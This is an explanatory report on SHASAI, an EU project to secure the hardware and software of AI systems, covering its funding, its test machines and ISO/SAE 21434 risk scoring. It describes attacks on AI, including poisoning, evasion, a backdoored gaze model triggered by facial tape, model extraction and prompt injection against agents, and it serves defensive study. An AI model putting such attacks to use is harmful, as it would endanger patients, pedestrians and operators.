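# SHASAI: the EU project to secure the hardware and software of AI systems

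## What SHASAI is and what an AI system consists of

SHASAI, short for Secure Hardware and Software for AI systems, is a European Union project to protect AI systems against deliberate attack. An AI system here means a trained model together with its data, the software around it and the hardware it runs on. IKERLAN, a technology research centre in Mondragón in the Basque Country, coordinates the project, which has 16 partners from Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye and holds EU grant 101225866. The project runs for 42 months, from 1 November 2025 to the end of April 2029. It was announced in a press release, *Securing AI systems against growing cybersecurity threats* (2026), dated 5 January. Two partner universities publish other dates. Radboud University's *SHASAI* page lists an end date in July 2030, and Mondragon University's *Secure Hardware and Software for AI systems*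 lists a start date of 1 June 2024. The 2024 start date cannot be right, because applications for the funding opened only on 27 June of that year.

CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists sixteen participating organisations: five in Spain, four in Germany, three in Italy and two each in the Netherlands and Türkiye. Seven of them declared themselves small or medium-sized companies when they signed the grant agreement.

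### Money and selection

SHASAI is funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, which has a planned budget of about EUR 95.5 billion. A small part of that goes to cybersecurity. The *Topic Booklet* from NCC-DE, Germany's national coordination centre for cybersecurity, puts the cybersecurity share of the programme's civil-security work for 2023 and 2024 at EUR 119.1 million.

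SHASAI is funded as an Innovation Action, a type of EU grant for prototypes, tests and demonstrations that bring technology close to use. The EU covers all the eligible costs of non-profit partners but only 70 per cent of a company's. Companies pay the rest themselves, so they presumably expect to have something to sell at the end, and the project's abstract on CORDIS mentions "commercializing methods and tools". The grant is a lump sum, which means the EU fixes the amount in advance, doesn't ask for accounts of actual spending, and pays only part of it if the partners leave work undone.

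The EU divides its calls for proposals into topics, and SHASAI applied under HORIZON-CL3-2024-CS-01-01. The topic text, which NCC-DE's *Approaches and tools for security in software and hardware development and assessment* reproduces, concerns software and hardware in general. It complains that developers put fast release before security, and it asks for continuous assessment on the ground that software changes with every update. AI comes up in it only as a tool for defenders, for example to detect intrusions. The SHASAI partners turned this round and made AI systems the thing to protect. (The 2023 call had a separate topic on the security of AI, for which FFG's *Liste geförderter Projekte HEU und DEP* (2025), a list from Austria's research funding agency, names three other projects.)

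For the 2024 topic, the EU planned six projects at EUR 4 million to EUR 6 million each. NCC-DE gives the total as EUR 37.0 million, while DevelopmentAid's *Approaches and tools for security in software and hardware development and assessment* (2022), a tender website's copy of the European Commission's notices, gives EUR 32 million. The higher figure fits later accounts better. According to NCC-DE's *Report on Publication of Statistics on Closed Calls for Proposals*, the 2024 call as a whole went over budget by EUR 6.9 million, or 11.5 per cent, which implies a budget of about EUR 60 million. The call's only other topic, on cryptography, had EUR 23.4 million, which brings the total to EUR 60.4 million if this topic had EUR 37.0 million.

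SHASAI was one of six proposals funded under its topic. The Commission reported 103 submissions in its notice of 16 January 2025, while NCC-DE counts 102, probably because its statistics leave out withdrawn and invalid ones. On either count, the success rate was just under 6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent in the cybersecurity call of 2021 and 8.0 per cent in that of 2024. Evaluators judged two thirds of all proposals from 2021 to 2024 good enough to fund, but most of these went unfunded because there was not enough money. SHASAI's selection therefore suggests that experts thought very highly of the written plan, which they assessed before any of the tools existed.

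A search found no figure for SHASAI's exact grant, so this estimate uses the topic's range of EUR 4 million to EUR 6 million. That range is plausible because the average Innovation Action in the four calls received EUR 5.1 million, for 14 partners and 36 months. Split evenly among SHASAI's 16 partners, the grant would give each EUR 250,000 to EUR 375,000, which might pay for one full-time engineer per partner over the three and a half years.

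In *EU launches SHASAI initiative to harden artificial intelligence systems against new risks*, on the website GCN, Kyle L. (2026) misnamed the project "Securing and Hardening AI Systems Against Intrusions" and put its initial funding at EUR 50 million. That is more than the budget of the whole topic, which six projects share.

### From a camera image to an action

The abstract on CORDIS lists four things that need protection: models, datasets, dependencies (the components a developer takes from others) and the underlying hardware and software infrastructure. Following a single picture through a machine helps show why a project would want to cover all four. Suppose a small vehicle carries a camera and a model that detects pedestrians, and somebody steps off the kerb in front of it.

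Light passes through the lens onto the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells, and the sensor turns the brightness at each cell into a number. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with three values per pixel, is a list of 921,600 numbers. An attacker can interfere at this stage without touching the vehicle, by dazzling the camera with a strong lamp or putting a printed pattern in its view.

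Software then reads the numbers, crops and resizes the picture, and rescales the values to the model's input range. Most of this code comes from libraries that the vehicle's manufacturer did not write. An attacker who finds a flaw in a library, or slips altered code into an update, could change the picture after it leaves the camera. They could also take over the whole computer, and then they would not need to fool the model.

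The model itself is a long calculation with a fixed structure and a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In symbols,

y = f(x, w)

where x is the picture, w the weights, f the structure of the calculation and y the result, say a score of 0.94 for "pedestrian". The weights usually sit in a file, and an attacker who reaches the file can copy it, alter it or put another in its place.

A chip carries out the calculation. It fetches weights from memory, multiplies, adds, and writes the results back, millions or billions of times for one picture. The chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it is processing, so a person with a probe nearby may be able to work out some of the weights. A disturbance of the supply voltage or the memory can also flip a bit, and a single wrong bit can change a weight by many orders of magnitude.

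Finally, control software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the software responds to a score of 0.94 by sending a command to the brakes over the vehicle's internal network. An attacker on that network can block the command or forge a different one, so the vehicle may keep driving even if the picture, the weights and the arithmetic were all correct.

The model is therefore one of five parts, and often not the easiest to attack. Much of the research on attacks against AI considers only the model and assumes the attacker already has access to it. In a real machine the attacker must first gain that access, often through ordinary flaws in software or hardware. This is the best reason for treating hardware, software and model in one project, as SHASAI proposes to do. The earlier EU project Sec4AI4Sec, in CORDIS's *Cybersecurity for AI-Augmented Systems*, also counts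 both data and AI-driven software among the parts of such a system.

### Training and inference

Datasets had no part in the events on the street. They did their work earlier, in training, the stage at which developers set the weights. They collect examples, each a picture x together with the right answer y, and run an algorithm that adjusts w step by step until the total error over all the examples is small:

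choose w to minimise L(f(x₁, w), y₁) + L(f(x₂, w), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ, w), yₙ)

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss L measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Inference means using the trained model, with its weights fixed, on a new picture for which nobody has supplied the answer.

The distinction between training and inference matters for security because an attack on training can reach further. Someone who interferes at inference has to affect each input, for example by keeping the pattern in view of the camera, whereas someone who tampers with the training data does it once and every copy of the resulting model carries the effect. The effect is also hard to trace afterwards, because a programmer can read through suspicious code but can't find the fault by reading a file of ten million weights.

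Few manufacturers train a model from scratch. They usually download a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general dataset, and continue training it on a smaller set of their own pictures. The effects of the first training carry over into their model, though they have generally not seen the original data.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long sought to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody can change it without authorisation, and availability means that it works when someone needs it. In the vehicle, a competitor who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, as does anyone who recovers faces from the training pictures. A forged brake command breaches integrity. If an attacker floods the computer with so much data that the score arrives two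 seconds late, too late to protect a person in the road, the system has lost availability.

Checking integrity takes more care in an AI system than in conventional software. A standard method for software is to compute a short fingerprint of a file and compare it with the one the manufacturer published. If a single bit of the file has changed, the fingerprints differ. The printed pattern in front of the camera changes no file, program or weight, so all the fingerprints match even though an attacker has caused the wrong output. Fingerprints also miss poisoned training data, because the manufacturer computes them from a model that is already bad. They are still necessary, since without them anyone could swap the file unnoticed, but they detect only changes made after the manufacturer computed them.

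### Security, safety and robustness

Security concerns harm that an adversary causes on purpose, while safety concerns accidents, such as those caused by a worn brake, a loose cable, or a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. A model or a whole system is robust if its output stays correct when its input or surroundings change. Either the weather or an attacker can cause such a change, so the term "robustness" is used in discussions of both safety and security.

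The first two differ largely in probability. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one picture out of 10,000, and the misses fall at random. A safety engineer can manage that risk, because the camera takes many pictures a second, the detector will most likely get the next one right, and a second sensor can catch some of the remaining misses. But an attacker looks for the one picture in 10,000 and arranges for the camera to receive it repeatedly. The average error rate, which developers normally measure and report, is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform against an attacker.

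For this reason, researchers define robustness against an adversary by the worst case. A model is robust at a picture x, up to a size ε, if it gives the same answer for x + δ as for x, for every change δ no larger than ε. This requirement is strict, and it is hard to check because there are far too many possible changes to try them all. The definition also depends on how one measures the size of a change. A limit on how much each pixel may vary does not cover a sticker that changes a few hundred pixels completely.

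A system can have one of the three qualities and lack the others. A model that withstands every small change to its input is still easy to steal if its weights are stored unencrypted on a memory card. Security measures can also make a machine less safe. For example, a filter that discards suspicious pictures will sometimes discard a genuine one, which may show a person in the road. The filter's designer has to decide what the vehicle does next, and stopping is not always the safe choice. SHASAI's abstract uses the phrase "secure and safe" in its promises for both requirements and design, the two stages at which such a conflict is easiest to resolve.

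### The families of attack

The table lists the main families, with the property that each chiefly threatens.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data to change what a model learns | Integrity |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input | Integrity |
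| Model extraction | Copies a model's weights or behaviour without permission | Confidentiality |
| Privacy attack on training data | Works out from a model's answers what its training data contained | Confidentiality |
| Supply-chain attack | Gets in through a library, a model file or another component from outside | All three |
| Side-channel attack | Reads secrets from a device's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing | Confidentiality |
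| Fault injection | Disturbs a chip or its memory so that it computes wrongly | Integrity, availability |
| Denial of service | Overloads a system so that it answers late or not at all | Availability |

The families overlap. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, and a side channel is one way to extract a model. Encryption and access control protect a file of weights from a thief who breaks into a server. They are much less useful against a paying customer who sends the model a great many questions and trains a copy on the answers, or against someone who has bought the device and can open it. Irish Tech News' *cPAID*, an article on another EU project, lists poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and model theft as risks that traditional security cannot stop, which is an overstatement at least for theft.

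### The five stages

SHASAI organizes its work around the stages of an AI system's lifecycle, from first plan to daily use. The abstract on CORDIS lists five stages and what the project promises for each.

1. Requirements: a better method of risk assessment, with which developers would work out what could go wrong before they build anything.
2. Design: design patterns, meaning reusable solutions to recurring problems, for both software and hardware.
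3. Implementation: tools to find known vulnerabilities in software and hardware components, scan new code for flaws, detect poisoned data and backdoors in pretrained models, harden the hardware, and protect the developers' intellectual property.
4. Evaluation: a virtual testing platform with automated suites of attacks and defences.
5. Operation: services that monitor the running system for anomalies and respond with AI firewalls, which are filters on what goes into or comes out of a model, and with attestation, signed evidence from a device of which software it is running.

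The third stage is by far the broadest, covering at least five separate research problems. Some of these, such as detecting backdoors, have their own research literature. The abstract sets no targets for any stage, such as a detection rate or a limit on false alarms, so it gives outsiders no measure for judging the tools later. The partners will test the tools on a food-cutting machine, an eye-tracking communication aid and a remotely driven delivery vehicle. They intend the results to help manufacturers comply with EU laws such as the AI Act.

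The coordinator argues for spanning all five stages because present defences are piecemeal. According to the press release, the project aims to "move beyond fragmented security solutions and address AI cybersecurity as a lifecycle challenge". The vehicle example shows why this makes sense. Suppose the manufacturer downloads a pretrained model with a backdoor in it. Attestation won't detect the backdoor, because the vehicle is running exactly the software and weights that the manufacturer approved. A test suite of evasion attacks may well miss it too, since the testers don't know the trigger. Only a check on the model when it first arrives has a fair chance of catching the backdoor, and the manufacturer will run that check only if somebody listed pretrained models as a risk at the requirements stage.

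The argument supports passing information between stages more than it supports having a tool for every stage. A consortium of 16 partners could deliver five good sets of tools that are as separate as the products already on the market. The abstract calls the approach "holistic" but describes the tools stage by stage. It doesn't explain how the risks listed at the start would determine which attacks the testing platform runs, or how an attack on a vehicle in service would lead its makers to revise the risk assessment.

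## The three machines on which SHASAI will test its tools

SHASAI's partners have published a single line on each of the three machines. The abstract on CORDIS lists "Cutting machines" for the food industry, "Eye-tracking systems in augmentative and alternative communication" for health, and a "Tele-operated last mile delivery vehicle". It doesn't name any supplier or AI component, and Radboud University's page gives only the three sectors. To learn how the machines work, readers have to look at comparable ones, which may differ from SHASAI's in important details.

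### The cutting machine

AI is useful for cutting pork loins because no two have the same shape, so a machine has to measure each one to cut it well. A camera or laser scanner records the piece, and an AI model finds its outline by distinguishing the meat from the table. A planner then places the cuts inside the outline according to a rule, such as equal thickness, and a controller moves the blade along them.

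*Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (2024) describes a small version, with a webcam and a kitchen knife on the end of a robot arm. The vision software turns the webcam image into a path in x and y coordinates, which the arm follows to slice loins into chops, trim fat or cut cubes. An industrial cutter would be faster and probably enclosed, but should follow much the same order of steps.

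AI can also protect the workers. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera above such a robot and used a ready-made Google model to locate 21 points on a hand. If any of these points falls inside a zone around the knife, the robot stops. Their other safeguard, which uses no AI, is a force sensor on the knife that triggers an emergency stop when the resistance exceeds the highest value they measured in normal cutting. This happens when the blade hits the table or a bone hidden from the camera.

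Parekh and colleagues designed these safeguards against accidents. An attacker who wanted to injure somebody would have to defeat the hand detector, perhaps with a glove that the model doesn't recognise as a hand, or by feeding it an old picture of an empty table. The force sensor would help very little, because its threshold lets the blade pass through soft tissue, so a finger would be injured before the blade met bone. Machine builders have long relied on fixed guards and on light beams that cut the power when a hand breaks them. An attacker who can fool only the model can't get past those, so if SHASAI's cutter has them, injury is probably the least likely harm.

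Contamination is easier to cause, because an outline that is wrong by a centimetre can send the blade into a clamp or a bone, and splinters of metal or bone may end up in the food. Parekh and colleagues' robot photographs the meat before and after each cut, and if the meat has moved, a light warns the worker that the knife may have dragged it. But this check and the planning of the cuts both depend on pictures of the meat, so an attacker who controls the pictures can defeat both. The force sensor is more useful here because the attacker can't falsify its readings through the camera.

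The third harm is waste. A machine that cuts a 60 cm loin into chops 20 mm thick produces 30 chops. If a tampered model made every chop 21 mm thick, the machine would produce 28 and a scrap. Hardly anybody would notice the extra millimetre by eye, so the producer would lose two chops from each loin until somebody checked the weights.

### The eye tracker

Augmentative and alternative communication aids support or replace speech. One example is Hiru, an eye tracker from the Spanish company Irisbond. According to Zero Project, which collects innovations for disabled people, Hiru lets people with conditions such as cerebral palsy operate a computer with their eyes, and had over 7,000 users in 2022. CORDIS doesn't name the tracker that SHASAI will use.

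A typical tracker shines invisible infrared light at the user's face. The light leaves bright reflections on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and the pupil moves relative to these reflections when the eye turns. After a short calibration in which the user looks at a few known points, software measures the offset and converts it into a direction of gaze. Some trackers use only geometry for this conversion, while others use a trained model to find the pupil or to estimate the gaze directly from the picture. Irisbond mentions AI-based software in its description of Hiru on the Communication Matters website, but doesn't say which of these steps the software performs. To choose a word, the user holds their gaze on it for a set time, often around a second, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

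Small errors matter a good deal. At a distance of 60 cm, an error of one degree moves the estimated point on the screen by

60 cm × tan(1°) ≈ 1.05 cm

On a tablet 25 cm wide with ten keys in a row, each key is 2.5 cm wide, so its edges are 1.25 cm from its middle. When a user looks at the middle of a key, an error of one degree still selects that key, but an error of two degrees (2.1 cm) selects the neighbouring one.

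An attacker can produce far larger errors than this. In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025) trained a gaze model with a backdoor. They pasted a white square onto some faces in the training pictures and labelled those faces as looking in one direction. Four people then followed a red square from corner to corner of a 24-inch monitor with a webcam, with and without a piece of white tape on the face. Without the tape, the model's estimates were on average 9.8 to 18.9 degrees from the attacker's chosen direction, as they should be for people looking at the corners. With the tape, the distance fell to between 1.0 and 1.7 degrees, which is less than 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away.

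Four people are a small sample, and a webcam picture of the whole face differs from an infrared picture of the eyes. A tracker that calculates the gaze by geometry would not have this backdoor. Still, the choice of trigger is worrying for these users, because many of them have tape on their faces to hold a feeding tube, or wear a breathing mask, and Du and colleagues name face masks as another possible trigger. The trigger could therefore stay in view all day without anybody finding it odd. If an attacker pinned the gaze to one point, the device would keep selecting whatever was there. The attacker could not spell a sentence this way, but the user would be unable to speak through the device.

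Someone who locks the tablet or crashes its software achieves the same with less effort. The user may then be unable to report the fault or tell a carer that they are in pain.

An attacker who controls the tablet doesn't need to attack the model to speak as the user either, since they can send any text to the synthetic voice. Carers and doctors have little reason to doubt what they hear, and the user may have no other way to contradict it. The damage would be greatest if the words were consent to an operation or an instruction to a bank.

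A stolen log of selections would also reveal nearly everything the person has said, including passwords. Recordings of eye movements can reveal more. Irisbond also presents its technology as a way to diagnose neurodegenerative disease early, and a thief could analyse stolen recordings for the same purpose. Pictures of the eye can also identify a person, and a user can't replace an iris as they would a stolen password. Electronic Specifier's *Smart eye collaborates with sony on next-generation interior sensor* describes a near-infrared camera for cars that works with software to recognise people by face or iris.

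### The remotely driven delivery vehicle

Ona is an electric vehicle built for the "last mile", the final leg of a parcel's journey from a local depot to the customer. According to a description on b2match, a site where companies look for project partners, it has six wheels, carries up to 100 kg, and finds its way through streets and pedestrian areas with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Ona drives itself, unlike a remotely driven vehicle, which a person in an office drives for some or all of the trip.

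*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes such a driver's workplace: three curved monitors, a steering wheel, pedals and a seat on a moving platform. The vehicle sends the driver video, sound and vibration, and the driver sends back steering and throttle commands. The driver takes over when the vehicle's perception model becomes too uncertain about what is in front of it. An attacker who manipulates the model could make it uncertain and force a handover at a bad moment, or make it confidently wrong, so that no handover takes place and the vehicle drives on towards a person it has failed to detect.

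The remote driver always sees the street as it was a moment ago. At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, a delay of 300 milliseconds means that the vehicle travels

5.6 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 1.7 m

before anything the driver does can affect it. If the driver also needs a second to react, the vehicle has gone 7.2 m by the time it starts to brake. Germany's regulation on remote driving, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), has a word for the distance that delay in the data link adds, *Fahrtverzug*.

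Measured delays are somewhat shorter than 300 milliseconds. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, tested a system in the Italian city of Modena. In the laboratory, an event in front of the camera took 150 to 160 milliseconds to appear on the screen. The mobile network (5G) added 18 to 20 milliseconds, and a short-range radio link to roadside antennas added only 2 or 3. They put the total at 162 to 178 milliseconds and call this adequate, though they say such systems usually aim for 100 to 150. Their total excludes the time commands take to reach the vehicle, so 300 milliseconds for the full loop is quite possible on a poor connection. In drives at an average of 30 km/h, the mobile network delivered nearly all data packets on most of the route but only about 90 per cent in some dense streets and at some junctions.

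Encryption and signed commands keep outsiders from watching the video or steering the vehicle, as long as the keys stay secret. They don't prevent someone from jamming the radio signal, or from delaying genuine video by half a second so that the driver steers by an old picture. The vehicle and the driver's station therefore have to timestamp every message and treat any that arrive too late as lost.

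If the link fails, the vehicle can't drive on blind, so it has to stop by itself. The German regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. It requires a "minimal-risk state", in which the vehicle stands still in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) argues that braking hard at once, the obvious way to reach that state, is dangerous because the driver behind can't anticipate it. From drone recordings of a city street, the researchers took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another and simulated what would happen if the one in front lost its link and braked. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a collision. The ranges come from two models of how the driver behind brakes.

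| Reaction time of the driver behind | Hard braking (3.4 m/s²) | Moderate braking (1.7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |

These are not crash rates. Brettin and colleagues point out that many of the moments come from the same pair of vehicles, and that they did not model how often links fail. Moderate braking also has a drawback. From 20 km/h, a vehicle needs 9 m to stop at the lower rate, compared with 4.5 m at the higher one, and a pedestrian may be standing within that extra distance. One proposal is for the remote driver to always keep a clear corridor ahead that is long enough for the vehicle to stop in, but this may be impossible in narrow streets.

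An attack makes the problem worse than the simulation suggests. Accidental link failures happen at random moments, most of them harmless, but an attacker with a jammer can wait until a lorry is close behind. A fallback that is acceptable for accidental failures may therefore be unacceptable for attacks, and the designers have to consider this when they score the vehicle's risks.

The published incidents with remote drivers were accidents, but they give some idea of what an attacker could do with control of the link. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports three crashes in which a Tesla employee had remotely taken over a stuck car. The cars hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h) in July 2025, a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, and a tree stump at 2 mph in May 2026. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote drivers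 intervene, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. If trained staff with a working link hit fixed objects at these speeds, an attacker could certainly do so too.

Tesla's competitor Waymo uses a design that would give an attacker much less control over the car. Its remote staff send advice, which the car's own software can reject. The one exception lets specially trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used this outside training. A forged message could therefore do only limited damage even if the encryption failed. SHASAI's vehicle is "tele-operated", which suggests direct control, though its designers could still cap its speed or steering.

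### Whether the results will carry over to other systems

According to the abstract on CORDIS, the machines' "heterogeneity and complementarity maximize the transferability of solutions". This is plausible, since a tool that works on a knife, a tablet and a vehicle without much change is probably not tied to any of them. But the argument holds only if the partners try the same tool on all three. If they test the backdoor detector only on the eye tracker and attestation only on the vehicle, the differences between the machines make it harder to infer that either tool would work elsewhere. The abstract doesn't specify which tools will be tested on which machine.

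All three machines probably use cameras and run at least part of their software on a small computer inside the machine, which an attacker may be able to open or stand next to. All three also act on the physical world, if speech counts as an action. Defences that don't depend on what the model calculates, such as hardened chips, attestation and checks on software libraries, should transfer well between them.

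Defences for the models themselves, however, may not transfer from one machine to another. Du and colleagues took two methods for detecting backdoors in classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and adapted them to gaze models. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Across several attacks and two datasets, the adapted methods scored between 0.39 and 0.53, while the method Du and colleagues designed for gaze models scored 0.99 or more. This is partly because the older methods try every possible answer in turn, and there are infinitely many possible gaze directions. They adapted the older methods themselves while proposing a rival, and someone without that interest might have adapted them better. Even so, a detector that the partners build for the vehicle's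 pedestrian model may well fail on the eye tracker. The cutting machine could be a more promising second test for a gaze defence, since the position of a cut also varies continuously.

The machines differ most in what should happen after an alarm. The cutter can nearly always stop, though some production is lost. Stopping the vehicle is sometimes dangerous. If the eye tracker shuts down whenever its input looks suspicious, its user is left without it, which is what an attacker might have wanted. The partners may be able to use the same method to detect attacks on all three machines, but they will have to design the response and set the tolerable number of false alarms separately for each.

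The choice of machines also leaves out much of today's AI, especially large language models and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Their main input is text, and an attacker can make a model follow instructions hidden in a web page or an e-mail. A filter that looks for altered pixels can't detect these instructions. Most of these models also run in data centres, where an outsider can't hold a probe to the chip. A communication aid might use a language model to suggest the next word, but the abstract doesn't mention one. Systems that judge people from written records, for example in lending or recruitment, are missing as well. SHASAI's work on software libraries and pretrained models is likely to be its most useful part for all these systems, because their developers also build on components made by others.

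## Assessing risks and choosing a secure design before building

The abstract on CORDIS mentions an "enhanced risk assessment methodology" but doesn't name the method SHASAI's partners plan to enhance. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, is an obvious candidate for the delivery vehicle, and its steps would suit the cutter and the eye tracker with few changes. *Towards trusworthy AI* (2023), from two institutions near the coordinator, the Basque research centre Tecnalia and the University of the Basque Country, introduces a similar security risk assessment method for AI systems in general.

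### From a list of assets to a risk value

Analysts who follow ISO/SAE 21434 first list the assets, which are the things whose loss or alteration would harm someone. For the delivery vehicle, these include the detector's weights, the camera images, the brake and steering commands, the keys that protect the radio link, and the program that installs updates. For each asset, they note which property must be protected, such as integrity for the weights and confidentiality for the keys. They then describe the damage that losing that property would cause and rate its safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe.

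Next they write the threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. An entry such as "hackers" is too vague, because the later ratings depend on each attacker's access. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) distinguishes five attackers by their access: the owner, a workshop, a stranger with minutes or hours at the vehicle, an analyst who buys the same part second-hand and studies it in a laboratory, and a remote intruder who can run code but has no physical access. The owner is easy to overlook, but a delivery company that disables the speed limiter on its own vehicles endangers everyone else on the pavement.

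An attack path is the chain of steps from the attacker's way in to the damage. Analysts often draw the paths as a tree with the attacker's goal at the top. They should look for the easiest path before considering sophisticated ones, because an attacker who can read a key through an open debug port doesn't need to extract it by measuring the chip's power use. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven went through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on the encryption itself.

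Analysts can rate how feasible a path is by adding up points for five factors. The standard's point values are examples, and companies may use their own.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
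| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analysts then look up the risk value in a matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces from the standard:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
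|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Finally, they decide how to treat each risk. They can avoid it by removing its source, reduce it with a control, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. In Breier and Hou's experience, many companies reduce every risk rated 3 or more.

The standard also offers two quicker ways to rate feasibility. One considers only how close the attacker has to get, and the other uses CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. Both give every attack that needs physical contact a very low feasibility rating. A key shared by the whole fleet and reachable through an open debug port gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. The quicker methods would suit SHASAI badly, because strangers can touch a parked delivery vehicle and many carers handle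 a patient's tablet.

### What changes when the system contains AI

The steps are the same for AI systems, but AI adds assets and attacks that a specialist in brakes or networks may not know. Three public references help with these.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The version described in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and it introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" that it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. The label gives analysts a firmer basis than intuition for rating feasibility, though a single new publication may bring a technique that is only "feasible" today into common use. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with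 CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and that a project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Many of the recent additions concern language models and agents, so they are less useful for assessing a pedestrian detector.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines terms for attacks on AI and their countermeasures. The OECD's catalogue entry on the document, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), lists its headings as the lifecycle stage of the attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings work well as fields in a threat model. For an attack that uses a pattern on the street, an analyst would write that it happens at inference and that the attacker wants the detector to miss people, can change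 the scene but not the software, and has never seen the model's weights.

The European standards body ETSI sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal, in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. Their threat modelling should cover data poisoning and attacks that recover training data, and they must repeat it whenever they add or change a setting. If developers can't remove a threat, they must tell the operator, who must tell the users. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls. The standard contains no scoring method, so a manufacturer still needs something like ISO/SAE 21434 to decide which threats to deal with first.

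### Two attacks on the delivery vehicle

The following scores are illustrative. They assume a vehicle that drives at up to 20 km/h and could hit a person it fails to detect. The impact is severe because the collision could kill a child or a frail person.

In one attack path, an intruder tampers with a model update. The manufacturer sends new weights from a server over the mobile network, and the vehicle checks the file against a fingerprint from the same server. An intruder who breaks into the server can therefore replace both and get vehicles to install a detector that overlooks some pedestrians.

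In the other path, the attacker projects an image onto the street that makes the detector misread the scene. This requires a projector and some weeks of trials on similar detectors, but no access to the vehicle.

The manufacturer then adds one control, a digital signature. It signs each update with a secret key on a computer that has no network connection, and the vehicle rejects any file without a valid signature. The intruder now has to steal the key to get a bad update accepted.

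| Factor | Tampered update, no signature | Tampered update, with signature | Manipulated road scene, with or without signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | Medium |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The signature lowers the risk of a tampered update from 4 to 2. It doesn't protect against the projector attack, because the attacker in the street doesn't change any files. The manufacturer needs a different control for that.

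The table also shows a weakness of the matrix. Both attacks start at 4, although the projector endangers people at one street corner and the update could reach every vehicle in the fleet. The matrix can't show this difference because "severe" is the top of its scale. Breier and Hou account for it by separately recording whether an attack stays with one vehicle or spreads to others.

Published ratings of real attacks give some idea of whether the score for the road scene is reasonable. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used ISO/SAE 21434 to rate attacks on vehicle cameras from the research literature. Of 14 attacks that work through the physical scene, they gave five a risk of 4 or 5 and six a risk of 1 or 2. The low scores went mostly to attacks that need the detector's internals or special equipment. Two attacks with projected images received a 5, compared with the 4 in the table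 above. This may partly be because Kühr and colleagues leave out elapsed time. Without the 4 points for elapsed time, the sum in the table falls to 11, which is high feasibility and also gives a risk of 5.

### Ratings rest on judgement and go out of date

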